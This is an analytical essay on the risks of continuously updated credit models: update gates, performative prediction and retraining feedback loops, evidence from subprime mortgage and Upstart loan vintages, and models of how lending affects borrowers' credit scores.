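Lenders validate a model before release by checking its predictions against loans it wasn't trained on. The result applies to that model, used with a particular cut-off on a particular mix of applicants. An update can change all three. As Akhtyamov points out, the usual controls depend on having a specific version with an owner, a test result and an approval, which a continuously changing system doesn't provide.

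His proposed solution is a "gate" that tests and records every change before it goes live. In the simulation, a change passed only if it clearly reduced the type of error it was meant to fix and made the system wrong on no more than 0.5% of the past cases it had got right. The gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of those 144 increased errors on a separate set of cases.

This kind of gate would be hard to use for loan defaults. In the simulation, the compliance rule changed, and the gate worked only if the old cases were relabelled under the new rule. When Akhtyamov kept the old labels, the gate rejected every change. A compliance team can relabel old cases once it has written down the new rule. A lender has no such rule for last month's loans and must wait to see which borrowers default, so it can test a change only on matured loans, which may be out of date.

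Small permitted errors can also add up. If each update spoiled a different 0.5% of the system's correct answers, 39 updates could leave about 18% of the originally correct answers wrong. That is a worst case, and Akhtyamov's simulation can't show how likely it is, because the gate admitted fewer than two changes per run on average. A lender can limit the damage by comparing each new version with a fixed earlier version as well as last week's.

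Even a complete record of changes may not explain what an AI agent did. Akhtyamov's design records every edit to the agent's instructions, but if an outside company supplies the language model, that company can change the model while the instructions stay the same. The lender would then have a new system to validate, even though it had not made an update.

### When predictions change repayment

A lender's decisions can affect whether a borrower repays, as well as who gets to borrow. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they predict. In its example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

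Suppose a lender charges more when it predicts more risk, and as a result borrowers default at a rate of 8% plus 0.2 points for every point of predicted risk. If the model predicts 8%, the default rate will be 9.6%. Retrained on that result, the model predicts 9.6%, and the default rate rises to 9.92%. With further retraining, the rate rises to 9.98% and eventually settles at 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call the model "performatively stable" at this point because retraining no longer changes it.

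A stable model isn't necessarily a good one for the lender or its borrowers. The 10% prediction is accurate only at the price set using it, and a lower price might have produced fewer defaults and more profit.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining will reach a single stable model if three conditions hold:

- **The error is strongly convex.** It rises steeply enough as the model's settings move away from the best ones. The minimum steepness is γ.
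- **The error is smooth.** Its slope doesn't change abruptly when the settings or the data change slightly. The maximum rate of change is β.
- **The data are not too sensitive to the model.** A change in the settings shifts the data by at most ε times as much, and ε is less than γ/β.

In the interest-rate example, with squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1, and it is 0.2. If each extra point of predicted risk instead raised defaults by 1.1 points, every retraining would raise both the predicted risk and the interest rate.

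Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing. It may still settle in that case. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, says only that settling is no longer guaranteed.

The original paper simulates lending with credit data on 18,357 people, in which applicants could change three items on their record, such as how much of their available credit they used. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change these items only slightly, but did not settle when they could change them a lot. Updating in small steps also settled in some cases where the theory did not guarantee it. The changes did not affect whether applicants repaid, and the outcomes had no delay.

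The interest-rate example still settles when feedback is delayed, but very slowly, because each step needs matured outcomes from loans made at the latest rate. With a nine-month delay, moving from 8% to 9.98% takes 27 months, even if the system retrains every week.

Cut-offs cause more trouble, because a tiny change in a prediction can lead to a different decision. Suppose a lender offers a smaller loan to anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 14%. One group of borrowers defaults at 12% on small loans and 16% on full-sized ones, and the model doesn't take loan size into account. If the model predicts 16%, the group gets small loans and defaults at 12%. The retrained model then predicts 12%, so the group gets full-sized loans and defaults at 16%. If the lender keeps retraining on the latest results, the prediction will alternate between 16% and 12% forever.

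Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, propose a way to avoid such cycles. Their method chooses at random among the successive models that a suitable learning algorithm has produced. In the example, an algorithm that averages all past results would hover just above and below 14%. The random mixture is stable in the weaker sense that, on the data it generates, no single model would have predicted noticeably better on average. This result holds however people respond to predictions, but it concerns prediction error, not profit. Choosing models at random would also mean that similar applicants sometimes got different offers.

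According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), earlier methods of this kind had to deploy many models, and greater precision required even more. If a lender had to wait nine months for results from each of 20 models, the process would take 15 years.

Lenders also affect one another, since a person declined by one may apply to another. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) combines these effects into a single number that must stay below 1 to guarantee that retraining settles. Suppose that a change in either of two lenders' models shifts that lender's own next model by 0.6 times as much, and its rival's by 0.5 times as much. Each lender would be stable alone, but the combined number is 1.1. The paper shows that in some systems where the number is above 1, prediction errors keep accumulating whatever retraining rule each party uses, if each sees only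 local information.

### The case for frequent updating

A lender that never updates its model also takes a risk. Its applicants, competitors and prices change, and people may learn what the model rewards. In the American loan-officer study, for example, the default model failed within a year on the bonus group's loans. Retraining is a reasonable response, and work on performative prediction suggests that it often leads to a stable model.

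Frequent updates help most when something changes for all borrowers at once. If unemployment jumps in March, people who borrowed last summer will start missing payments that spring, so the lender doesn't have to wait for its March loans to mature. Suppose the downturn adds three percentage points to lifetime losses on new loans. A lender making $50m of loans a month would lose an extra $1.5m on each month's loans. If it responds after two months instead of nine, it could avoid up to $10.5m of losses.

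Older loans can reveal a recession, but not a mistake in the system's latest update. If the system has started approving a new kind of risky borrower, the older loans don't include those borrowers and will look normal. Fast recalibration can therefore protect a lender from a recession much better than from the system's own errors.

The benefit of retraining also depends on how quickly conditions change. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) separates changes caused by the model from changes with outside causes. In its credit-scoring simulation, retraining did better when the randomly changing outside population had less influence on the data. In PaMIR's test, retraining more often brought only a small gain, but the data had no drift.

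### Updating on repayments or on approvals

These arguments for frequent updating assume that the system learns from repayment. Repayment data arrive late, but the lender can use them to tighten its criteria when defaults rise and loosen them when defaults fall. Loosening raises approvals and conversions whatever happens to defaults, so frequent updates based on those measures make the lender loosen faster.

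A system that learns only from the errors that are easy to see can adopt changes that make it worse, as Akhtyamov's simulation shows. Analysts reviewed every case that the compliance screen flagged, so they found all its false alarms, but they checked only 5% of the cases it cleared and missed most of the risky ones. When Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a rule that accepted any change producing fewer visible errors, the system adopted 309 harmful changes. In 49 of 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one set of runs, it missed 80% on average, while its false-alarm rate looked as good as that of a perfectly updated screen.

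The visible errors were a useful guide when the new rule only raised the ownership threshold for flagging a case, because the screen needed loosening. Similarly, approvals are a useful guide only until the lender reaches its break-even point.

Many systems could respond to both signals. Suppose approvals push the cut-off a little looser each month, adding g percentage points to the loss rate, while late repayment data pull it back:

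x(t+1) = x(t) + g − k x(t−d)

If this system settles, the lender's loss rate stays above its target by g/k. With g at 0.1 points and k at 5%, that gap is two points. The lender could reduce it by raising k, but with a 12-month delay, values above 12.6% a month cause growing swings. Adjusting k alone therefore can't bring the gap below 0.8 points. To get closer to its target, the lender would have to weaken the push from approvals, shorten the delay or account for the corrections it has already made.

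## What past loan vintages show

Many past vintages looked good at first and then defaulted more than the lender expected, but it is hard to tell why. The lender may have loosened its standards, or riskier people may have started to apply. Its model may have misjudged borrowers, or the economy may have got worse after it made the loans. Only some of these causes are related to optimising for approvals. American subprime mortgages provide the most detailed evidence, and Upstart, an automated lender, has also published enough about its loans for outsiders to examine them.

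### Why age, vintage and date are hard to separate

A loan's age is today's date minus the date the lender made it, so anyone who knows two of these three facts also knows the third. Suppose a lender records the share of open loans that default in each quarter:

| Vintage | 2 quarters old | 3 quarters old | 4 quarters old |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Second quarter | 1.10% | 1.10% | 1.10% |
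| Third quarter | 1.21% | 1.21% | 1.21% |

At least two explanations fit the table. The most obvious is that each vintage is 10% riskier than the one before. Another is that all three vintages are equally good, but the economy raises default risk by 10% every quarter while ageing lowers it by about 9%. Within a vintage, the two effects would cancel out. A newer vintage would still look worse at the same age because it reaches that age later, in a weaker economy.

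Any model that splits a default rate into age, vintage and date effects needs an extra assumption, such as that the date effect follows unemployment. Suppose the logarithm of the default rate is the sum of the three effects. Because date equals vintage plus age, adding c × age to the age effect and c × vintage to the vintage effect, then subtracting c × date from the date effect, leaves the total unchanged. More data of the same kind won't show which split is correct.

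Sudden changes are easier to attribute than trends because a jump in unemployment affects loans of every vintage, while a looser cut-off affects only loans made afterwards.

Researchers can also choose comparisons that rule out some of the causes:

| Comparison | What it holds constant | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Similar borrowers in different vintages | Recorded borrower characteristics | The economy and anything the lender didn't record |
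| Different lenders' loans from the same month | Loan age and the economy | Different kinds of people apply to each lender |
| Borrowers just above and below a cut-off | Loan age, the economy and almost everything about the borrower | Other rules that use the same cut-off |
| An old model's predictions and new loans' results | Recorded borrower characteristics | The economy and changes in how the lender chooses borrowers |

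A lender can tell looser standards from a riskier applicant pool by running its old approval rule on its new applications. If the old rule would have declined many of the newly funded borrowers, the lender's standards have changed. If the old rule would have approved them too, the extra defaults must come from the economy, the loan terms or something about the applicants that the rule doesn't capture.

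Sometimes a rise in defaults can't be divided between looser lending and a weaker economy. Suppose carefully chosen loans default at 4% in a good economy and 8% in a bad one, while looser loans default at 6% and 18%. If a lender loosens just before a recession, its default rate rises by 14 points, from 4% to 18%. Loosening alone would have added two points and the recession alone four, so the other eight come from the combination.

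### Subprime mortgages before the crash

Subprime mortgages are home loans to borrowers whom lenders consider risky, often because of a weak credit record. American lenders made $65 billion of them in 1995 and $500 billion in 2005. By 2006 they were securitising most of these loans, that is, bundling them and selling investors the right to the payments.

In *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (2011), Demyanyk and Van Hemert compared successive loan vintages after adjusting for borrower characteristics, loan terms and economic conditions, including house prices. They found that loan quality had fallen for six years in a row before the crisis.

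Unadjusted default rates hid much of this decline because house prices rose quickly between 2003 and 2005. A borrower who couldn't keep up the payments could often sell the house or refinance, so a bad loan ended in early repayment instead of default. Once prices fell, many borrowers owed more than their house was worth and could no longer pay off the loan by selling or refinancing.

The adjustment assumes that the measured conditions capture everything important about the economy. Still, a worsening economy is unlikely to explain why loans got worse in years when house prices were rising. Demyanyk and Van Hemert also found that, well before the crisis, mortgage rates partly reflected the growing risk of loans with small down payments, which suggests that some people in the market knew these loans were getting worse.

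### Borrowers on either side of a credit score of 620

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, examined one possible cause, the ease of selling a loan. They argued that investors preferred mortgages whose borrowers had a FICO score of at least 620. A borrower who scored 621 was almost the same risk as one who scored 619, but the lender could sell the first borrower's loan more easily, so it had less reason to check things that investors couldn't see, such as how secure the borrower's income was.

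The researchers used more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little or no proof of the borrower's income and assets, they found more than twice as many securitised loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The borrowers just above 620 should have been very slightly safer, but their default rate within two years was 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher, compared with an average default rate of 5%.

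For loans with full documentation, Keys and colleagues found a similar threshold at 600, with twice as many securitised loans just above it as just below, but no significant difference in defaults. They concluded that lax screening does less harm when the lender already has good documents.

They also used laws against predatory lending that New Jersey and Georgia passed and later repealed. The researchers expected the laws to make securitisation harder. While the states enforced them strictly, the jump in the number of loans at 620 and the gap in defaults both shrank, and both returned after the repeal.

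In the 2011 working paper *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman offered another explanation for the jump in defaults. In the 1990s, the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to use score cut-offs to decide how carefully to check an applicant, and the cut-offs spread through the industry's underwriting software. Applicants just below 620 got a closer check, so those who passed were better risks than their scores suggested. On this account, lenders would have checked applicants just below 620 more closely even if loans on both sides of the cut-off had been equally easy to sell.

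Keys and colleagues' main dataset contained only securitised loans, so it couldn't show whether lenders sold a larger share of loans above 620. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans the lenders had kept. They found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 and 660, but that the share of loans securitised didn't.

Bubb and Kaufman also disputed the evidence from the two states. They found that the states' laws had no effect on the securitisation rate. The laws restricted risky lending directly, so they could have changed defaults without affecting securitisation. Bubb and Kaufman also pointed out that Keys and colleagues' results showed no default gap at 620 for the period when the laws weren't in force, when the gap should have been clearest.

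Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought loans and one in which private firms did. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. The cut-offs also remained in 2008 and 2009, after private securitisation had collapsed. Among mortgages too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, defaults jumped at the cut-off even though the chance of securitisation did not.

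In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data that included loans banks had kept. They again found that securitisation affected the screening of subprime borrowers with little documentation, through both the share of loans sold and how quickly lenders sold them. Bubb and Kaufman object to studying low-documentation loans separately, because the amount of paperwork a lender asks for is part of its screening.

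Both sides accept that lenders checked borrowers above the cut-off less carefully and that more of those borrowers defaulted. This supports the idea that lighter checks can bring in more loans now and more defaults later, but it doesn't settle whether lenders relaxed their checks because they could sell the loans. The difference in defaults at the cut-off is also small compared with the rise in subprime defaults, although comparing two neighbouring scores can't measure securitisation's effect on the whole market.

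### Default models that stopped working

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a logistic regression to subprime loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of them on average. The model used recorded facts such as credit score, interest rate and loan size relative to house value. They then used it to predict defaults within two years on loans made from 2001 to 2006, when lenders securitised about 70%.

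The model underestimated defaults in every vintage, and the error grew over time. For loans made in 2004, it predicted that about 6.1% would default, but 13.9% did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. As a check, the researchers fitted a model to the earliest loans with little documentation and tested it on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, where the average error was close to zero.

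The borrowers' average FICO score rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, so by that measure they seemed to be getting safer. But the share of loans with little documentation also rose, from about 25% to 45%, and borrowers made smaller down payments.

Rajan and colleagues think lenders stopped collecting soft information because investors wouldn't pay for it. Interest rates support this explanation. Credit scores and relative loan size explained about 3% of the variation in rates between borrowers in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders were giving less weight to other information. The abstract of the later journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), describes an incentive to make loans that look good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported ones suggest a weaker borrower. The American bank's loan officers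 also relied more on hard information when the bank paid them for volume.

House prices explain some of the failure. When Rajan and colleagues added later price changes to the model and kept updating its training data, about half of the prediction error remained. The model had also underestimated defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising.

However, models can fail in the same way without a securitisation boom. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, studied millions of American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. They trained models on loans from one period and tested them on loans from another, counting a loan as a default if it reached 90 days past due or had another serious problem within two years. They tried logistic regression and machine learning methods, including a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Both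 kinds of model could be very inaccurate on loans from other periods, including those made after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared.

Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes in what a borrower's data mean. The same credit score or down payment may be followed by different patterns of job losses and house prices in different years. Training on loans from a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest. They warn that financial technology companies are especially exposed because they rely heavily on models. Their results also weaken Rajan and colleagues' case, since a model's failure isn't enough to show that lenders had worse incentives.

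### Upstart's loans from 2021 and 2022

Upstart's fast metrics rose sharply in 2021. According to FT Partners' *UPST Company Profile*, an investment bank's summary, the platform arranged $11.8 billion of loans that year, 241% more than in 2020. The number of loans more than quadrupled to 1.31 million, and the conversion rate rose by 8.5 percentage points to 23.7%, as defined at the time.

By March 2022, an analyst at Wedbush Securities had downgraded Upstart's shares because late payments were worsening on recently securitised loans from 2021 (S&P Global, 2022). In August, Upstart (2022) published the annual return it had targeted for each vintage and the return it now expected. The expected returns are the company's own estimates, which combine payments already received with forecasts of later ones.

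| Vintage | Target return | Expected return in July 2022 | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2020 | 7.3% | 11.5% | +4.2 |
| Q2 2020 | 9.3% | 13.5% | +4.2 |
| Q3 2020 | 9.7% | 13.0% | +3.3 |
| Q4 2020 | 9.1% | 11.1% | +2.0 |
| Q1 2021 | 8.4% | 8.2% | −0.2 |
| Q2 2021 | 7.7% | 5.0% | −2.7 |
| Q3 2021 | 7.7% | 3.5% | −4.2 |
| Q4 2021 | 7.5% | 3.3% | −4.2 |
| Q1 2022 | 7.4% | 5.2% | −2.2 |

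Upstart emphasised that an investor who had put the same amount into every vintage since 2018 could expect 9.8% a year, against a target of about 8%. But it arranged far more lending in the bad vintages than in the good ones. The simple average of the expected returns for the 2020 and 2021 vintages is 8.6%, slightly above their average target of 8.3%. Weighted by the amount lent each year, the average expected return is about 6.6%, well below the weighted target of 8.1%.

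Upstart's explanation was mainly economic. Government support during the pandemic had cut defaults in 2020 to about half of what the company expected, and the support ended in late 2021. Upstart attributed most of the later rise to a return to earlier default rates and to "a shift in credit risk profiles", which implies that the mix of borrowers had changed. It also showed that late payments on American personal loans, credit cards and car loans all fell in early 2021 and rose again in 2022.

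This explanation fits the table. Loans from early 2020 spent their riskiest months in a period of generous support, while loans from late 2021 reached the same age after that support had ended. A change in the economy alone could therefore have produced good vintages followed by bad ones, but so could looser lending in 2021. To tell these causes apart, an outsider would need to know how far other lenders' loans from the same quarters fell short of those lenders' forecasts.

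Upstart also said that it had expected the increase in defaults. If it had expected the full increase, it should have priced the loans accordingly, and they would have come closer to their targets. It may have expected a much smaller increase. Its chief executive at the time wrote in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022) that it wasn't realistic to expect Upstart's risk model to reliably predict major economic events or changes in policy. He said the company aimed to react faster than others and deliver the target return on average over a full economic cycle.

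Upstart cited default rates as evidence that its model still worked. Loans in its riskiest grade had defaulted about 16 times as often as those in its safest, while loans in the lowest FICO band had defaulted only about three times as often as those in the highest. However, a model that ranks borrowers well can still lead to large losses if it underestimates everyone's risk. The comparison with FICO also favours Upstart, since it covers only loans made on its own platform. Borrowers with low FICO scores probably got loans there because Upstart's model scored them well on their other data.

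Rating agencies provide an outside view of the losses, although the companies whose securities they rate usually ask for the ratings. Morningstar DBRS (2024) reported that losses on three pools of Upstart loans that investors had bought in 2021 were running above its original forecasts. The results for a pool securitised in 2022 were much worse:

| Upstart Securitization Trust 2022-1 | Share of the original loan balance |
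|---|---|
| Losses the agency first expected over the pool's life | 14.65% |
| Actual losses by February 2024, after recoveries | 21.11% |
| Losses the agency then expected over the pool's life | 33.75% |
| Balance still outstanding in February 2024 | 38.25% |

The agency had raised its loss forecast to 2.3 times the original figure and now expected about a third of the remaining balance to be lost. The gap between the two forecasts shows that an outside expert was surprised as well, but it doesn't directly measure the error in Upstart's model because both forecasts are the agency's.

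Losses in these pools fell unevenly on investors, who hold different classes of notes, because the lowest-ranking claims absorb losses first. When the 2022 pool was launched, KBRA put the protection for the safest notes at 33.50%. By February 2024, the pool's cash reserve and its surplus of loans over notes were gone, and Morningstar DBRS downgraded the Class B notes. Noteholders did better in two of the 2021 pools. KBRA (2026) reported in April that one had repaid all $671 million of its notes, and KBRA (2026) reported in May that another had repaid all $522 million. Full repayment shows that the protection was large enough, but the loans may still have performed worse than expected.

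Later investors got more protection. KBRA (2026) put the protection at 66.05% for the safest notes in a pool launched in April 2026. This figure isn't fully comparable with the earlier one because the newer pool also contains personal loans secured on cars.

Upstart denied that it had taken more risk to grow. Girouard told investors that credit quality came first and profit per loan second, and that growth was whatever remained. The figures above cannot confirm or refute this account. Even the rise in conversions could have come from a model trained on data from a period when few people defaulted.

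Results differed depending on who held the loans. Girouard wrote that all the vintages banks had kept between 2018 and 2021 were still expected to meet their targets. The banks set their own credit policies and mostly kept the safer loans, while investors bought the riskier ones. Holding the loans may have made the banks more careful, or the end of government support may have hurt riskier borrowers more.

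### Upstart's macro index and the end of its conversion metric

Upstart now publishes the Upstart Macro Index, an estimate of how much the economy is affecting defaults. A reading of 1.25 means economic conditions are causing 25% more defaults than the company's long-run baseline. Upstart regularly recalibrates its model to its latest view of the economy, and says the index closely reflects that view.

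The index has been above 1.0 since early 2022 and peaked at 1.68 in 2024. It was 1.49 in October 2026, and Upstart (2026) reported a rise to 1.53 on 3 November. By 3 December it was back at 1.49, according to the following month's release from Upstart (2026). Even a change this small can affect who gets a loan. Suppose a lender multiplied each applicant's baseline risk by the index and declined anyone with a default risk above 14.3%, as in the five-group example. An applicant with a baseline risk of 9.5% would be declined in November, with a predicted risk of 14.5%, but approved in December, with a predicted risk of 14.2%.

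Upstart calculates the index from losses on its own platform's loans, in an attempt to separate the effects of loan age, vintage and calendar date. If its model gradually approves riskier borrowers without detecting the added risk, some of the extra defaults could look like the effect of a worse economy. A reading above "normal" for almost five years might reflect a long hard period for Upstart's borrowers, a baseline that is too low, or this kind of error. Upstart warns that the index describes its own borrowers, not the whole economy, and that the company may revise past values.

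A mistaken diagnosis wouldn't matter much while the index was rising, because the lender would still become more cautious. But when the index fell, the lender would lower everyone's predicted risk, including that of borrowers whose extra risk had never come from the economy.

In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Upstart said that its model had detected higher risk and responded by approving fewer applicants and raising interest rates. The conversion rate fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third. A system designed only to maximise conversions wouldn't have done this. But most of the affected loans were still young a year later, so we can't tell from this episode whether the model tightened by the right amount.

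The conversion rate then became harder to follow. Upstart (2026) changed its definition in the fourth quarter of 2025 and reported 19.4% for that quarter, up from a restated 18.0% a year earlier. In August 2026 the company said it would replace the measure. PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026) quotes Paul Gu, who had become chief executive in May, calling the measure "so sensitive to the mixes that it's a little hard to interpret". Upstart (2026) left the conversion rate out of the highlights of its third-quarter results, although the release still defined it.

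Gu's reason is sound. When a company adds car loans, home-equity credit and small loans, its overall conversion rate can change even if nothing changes within any of these products. But dropping the figure also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when the company loosens or tightens its lending. Reporting a separate rate for each product would have kept that information while avoiding distortion from the changing product mix. Outsiders also can't tell from the decision which measures Upstart uses internally to tune its system.

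Upstart's 2026 forecasts show how fees can hold up while income from loans falls. In February it expected about $1.3 billion in fees and $1.4 billion in total revenue for the year. In November it expected $1.32 billion and $1.35 billion. Expected fees, most of which come in when loans are made, rose slightly. The rest of its expected revenue, which depends largely on interest and on changes in the value of the loans it holds, fell from roughly $100 million to $30 million. Upstart blamed the economy for pressure on its near-term outlook. The drop doesn't measure losses, because Upstart had also planned to hold fewer loans, which reduces interest income, and the February figures are rounded.

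Better tools for assessing the economy haven't removed the uncertainty about how existing loans will perform. In a 2025 shareholder letter, Upstart said tests on the period since 2022 showed that its newer tools would have performed better. Yet by June 2026, the company had added its fourth-quarter 2024 vintage to those it expected to miss their targets.

### How fintech borrowers compare with other borrowers

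One company's vintages can't show whether automated lenders in general make worse loans. In *Fintech Borrowers* (2021), Di Maggio and Yao compared Americans who took personal loans from financial technology companies with similar people in the same neighbourhoods who borrowed from traditional lenders. The fintech borrowers were significantly more likely to default. The comparison covers the same places and times, so a weak economy is unlikely to explain the difference.

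The higher default rate among fintech borrowers could still reflect who applies. Two people with the same credit record may choose different lenders because one needs money urgently or plans to borrow more. Di Maggio and Yao found that fintech borrowers' total debts grew faster than other borrowers' within months of taking the loan, which may account for some of the later defaults. They also found that fintech lenders probably allowed for the extra risk in their interest rates, so a higher default rate doesn't mean that the lender lost money or misjudged the risk.

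*The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser, Schnabl and Vickery, 2019) found a more favourable result. Fintech lenders processed mortgage applications about 20% faster than other lenders, without higher defaults. Their default rate on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a US government agency, was about a quarter lower. These lenders had to follow the agency's rules on whom they could lend to, so the findings are better evidence about faster processing than about looser approval. The banks described earlier that gained access to alternative data also saw some default rates fall as they extended more credit.

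### The likely causes, case by case

| Case | Optimising for approvals or volume | Model error | Economic change | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime mortgages, 2001–2006 | Plausible, but researchers dispute the role of loan sales | Strong evidence | Strong evidence, especially for the last vintages | Mixture: weaker lending, made much worse by falling house prices |
| Mortgages after 2008, in Kiefer and Mayock | No evidence | Strong evidence | Likely cause of the error | Models trained in one period failed in another |
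| Upstart loans, 2021 to early 2022 | Possible, but not shown | Strong evidence that forecasts were too optimistic | Strong evidence | Mixture: the economy and an underestimate of its effect, with some change in borrowers |
| Upstart's tightening in 2025 | Evidence against a pure conversion target | Too early to judge | The company's explanation | Probably a response to perceived economic risk |
| Upstart's vintage from late 2024 | Possible, but not shown | The company's earlier forecast was too high | Plausible | Unclear |
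| Fintech personal loans, in Di Maggio and Yao | Possible, but not shown | No clear evidence, as prices seem to reflect the risk | Unlikely | Different borrowers and more borrowing afterwards |
| Fintech mortgages, in Fuster and colleagues | No sign of harm | No sign of harm | Not applicable | Faster processing without more defaults |

None of these cases proves that software set to maximise approvals caused a bad vintage. The American bank's bonus pilot comes closer, because researchers knew what the bank rewarded and could compare officers working in the same year. Similar evidence about an automated lender would require the system's actual objective, records of declined applicants and a group of applications that the lender continued to judge by the old rules.

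## What delayed defaults do to borrowers

An approval improves some of the lender's metrics within days, but a borrower who can't afford the loan may not run into trouble until months later. If she defaults, she faces fees, debt collectors and a damaged credit record. Refusing someone who would have repaid also does harm, so judging whether a loan harmed a borrower requires comparing her situation with how she would have fared without it.

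### What a default costs the borrower

The borrower in the first section took out a $10,000 loan in January 2025 and stopped paying in October. By then she had paid $2,973, of which about $1,234 was interest, and she still owed about $8,260. The lender may add late fees and unpaid interest to that debt. It can also pass the account to a collection agency, which may pursue her long after the charge-off.

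The default also damages the borrower's credit record. American credit bureaus can generally report a charged-off debt for about seven years, and during that time other lenders may turn her down or charge her more. If her next three-year loan of $10,000 cost 30% a year instead of 20%, she would pay about $1,900 more in interest.

These harms come from defaulting, and they differ from the harms of being approved. The borrower received $10,000 and paid back less than a third of it. If the money repaired a car she needed for work, the loan may have left her better off despite the default. Comparing defaulters with borrowers who repaid wouldn't show whether approval harmed them, because people often default after losing a job or falling ill, which would have hurt them even without the loan.

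### A model of one loan's effect on a credit score

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) sets out a simple model of when lending helps or harms a group of borrowers. The model uses the credit score as a measure of a borrower's financial position and follows the score through a single round of lending.

For an applicant with score x, let ρ(x) be the probability of repayment. The lender gains u₊ on a repaid loan and loses u₋ on a default. The borrower's score rises by c₊ after repayment and falls by c₋ after default. If the lender approves the applicant:

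- the lender's expected utility is u(x) = u₊ρ(x) − u₋(1 − ρ(x))
- the expected score change is Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) − c₋(1 − ρ(x))

An applicant whom the lender declines keeps the same score. Let π(x) be the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) the probability that the lender approves someone with that score. The change in the group's average score is then

Δμ = sum over all scores of π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

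The group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative. Liu and colleagues call a decline "active harm". They use "relative harm" for cases where the group does worse than it would have under a profit-maximising lender.

If the lender approves applicants in the group from the highest score down, Δμ rises at first because each new borrower is likely to repay. It peaks when the next borrower's expected score change is zero. After that, each approval lowers Δμ, which eventually falls below zero if the group contains enough risky applicants.

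In their simulation, Liu and colleagues assume that repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. The expected change is therefore

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is zero when ρ is two-thirds. A loan to someone with a lower chance of repaying reduces that person's expected score.

The lender's break-even point is usually higher than the borrower's. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender needs a repayment probability of at least 80%. If a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the probability must be at least about 91%. Liu and colleagues prove that when the lender's break-even point is above the borrower's, a profit-maximising lender never causes active harm.

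### Bad for the lender, good for the average borrower

Loans between the two break-even points lose the lender money but raise the average borrower's score. The table applies the 75 and 150 points to the five earlier groups of 2,000 applicants and adds a sixth, riskier group.

| Default probability | Lender's expected profit per loan | Expected score change | Defaults per 2,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
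| 2% | $86 | +70.5 | 40 |
| 5% | $65 | +63.8 | 100 |
| 10% | $30 | +52.5 | 200 |
| 18% | −$26 | +34.5 | 360 |
| 30% | −$110 | +7.5 | 600 |
| 40% | −$180 | −15.0 | 800 |

A system that maximised approvals would start losing money with the 18% group, but on these assumptions it wouldn't lower a group's average score until it reached the 40% group. So a lender's losses from over-approval don't show that its borrowers are worse off on average.

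The average can also hide a lot of harm. In the 30% group, 1,400 people gain 75 points each and 600 lose 150 each. Those 600 may also face debt collectors, a harm the model leaves out. Liu and colleagues mention individual outcomes and the spread of scores as subjects for later research.

The model's reassuring result about profit also requires the lender's loss from a default, relative to its gain from a repaid loan, to be at least as large as the borrower's. With these score changes, the result fails if a default costs the lender less than twice what a repaid loan earns. For example, a lender that gains $200 on a good loan and loses $300 on a bad one breaks even at a repayment probability of 60%. It would profit from lending to someone with a 63% chance of repaying, although that person's expected score would fall by about 8 points. A platform that keeps its fee and bears no losses profits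 from a loan whatever the borrower's chance of repaying.

Some real loans seem to fall into this category. More than half of the deep subprime car loans in Lautier and colleagues' data defaulted. Even if every remaining borrower repaid, the average score change under the model would be about −42 points. The lenders charged at least 20% interest and could usually repossess the car, so they may still have expected a profit. The −42 figure is only a rough illustration, because the 75 and 150 points were assumed rather than measured on these borrowers.

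### When equal approval rates help and when they harm

Liu and colleagues built the model to test rules meant to protect disadvantaged groups. One rule, demographic parity, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Another, equal opportunity, requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. In both cases the lender makes as much profit as the rule allows.

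A hypothetical example shows why the results vary. Two groups each consist of five equal-sized bands. In group A, which is disadvantaged, the bands have repayment probabilities of 90%, 70%, 55%, 40% and 25%. In group B they are 98%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 60%. The table gives the share of group A that the lender approves and the change in the group's average score.

| Situation | Maximum profit | Equal approval rates | Equal opportunity |
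|---|---|---|---|
| A is 10% of applicants; a default costs 4 times the gain | 20% approved, +10.5 | 80% approved, −5.3 | 60% approved, +6.8 |
| A is 30% of applicants; a default costs 4 times the gain | 20% approved, +10.5 | 40% approved, +12.0 | 40% approved, +12.0 |
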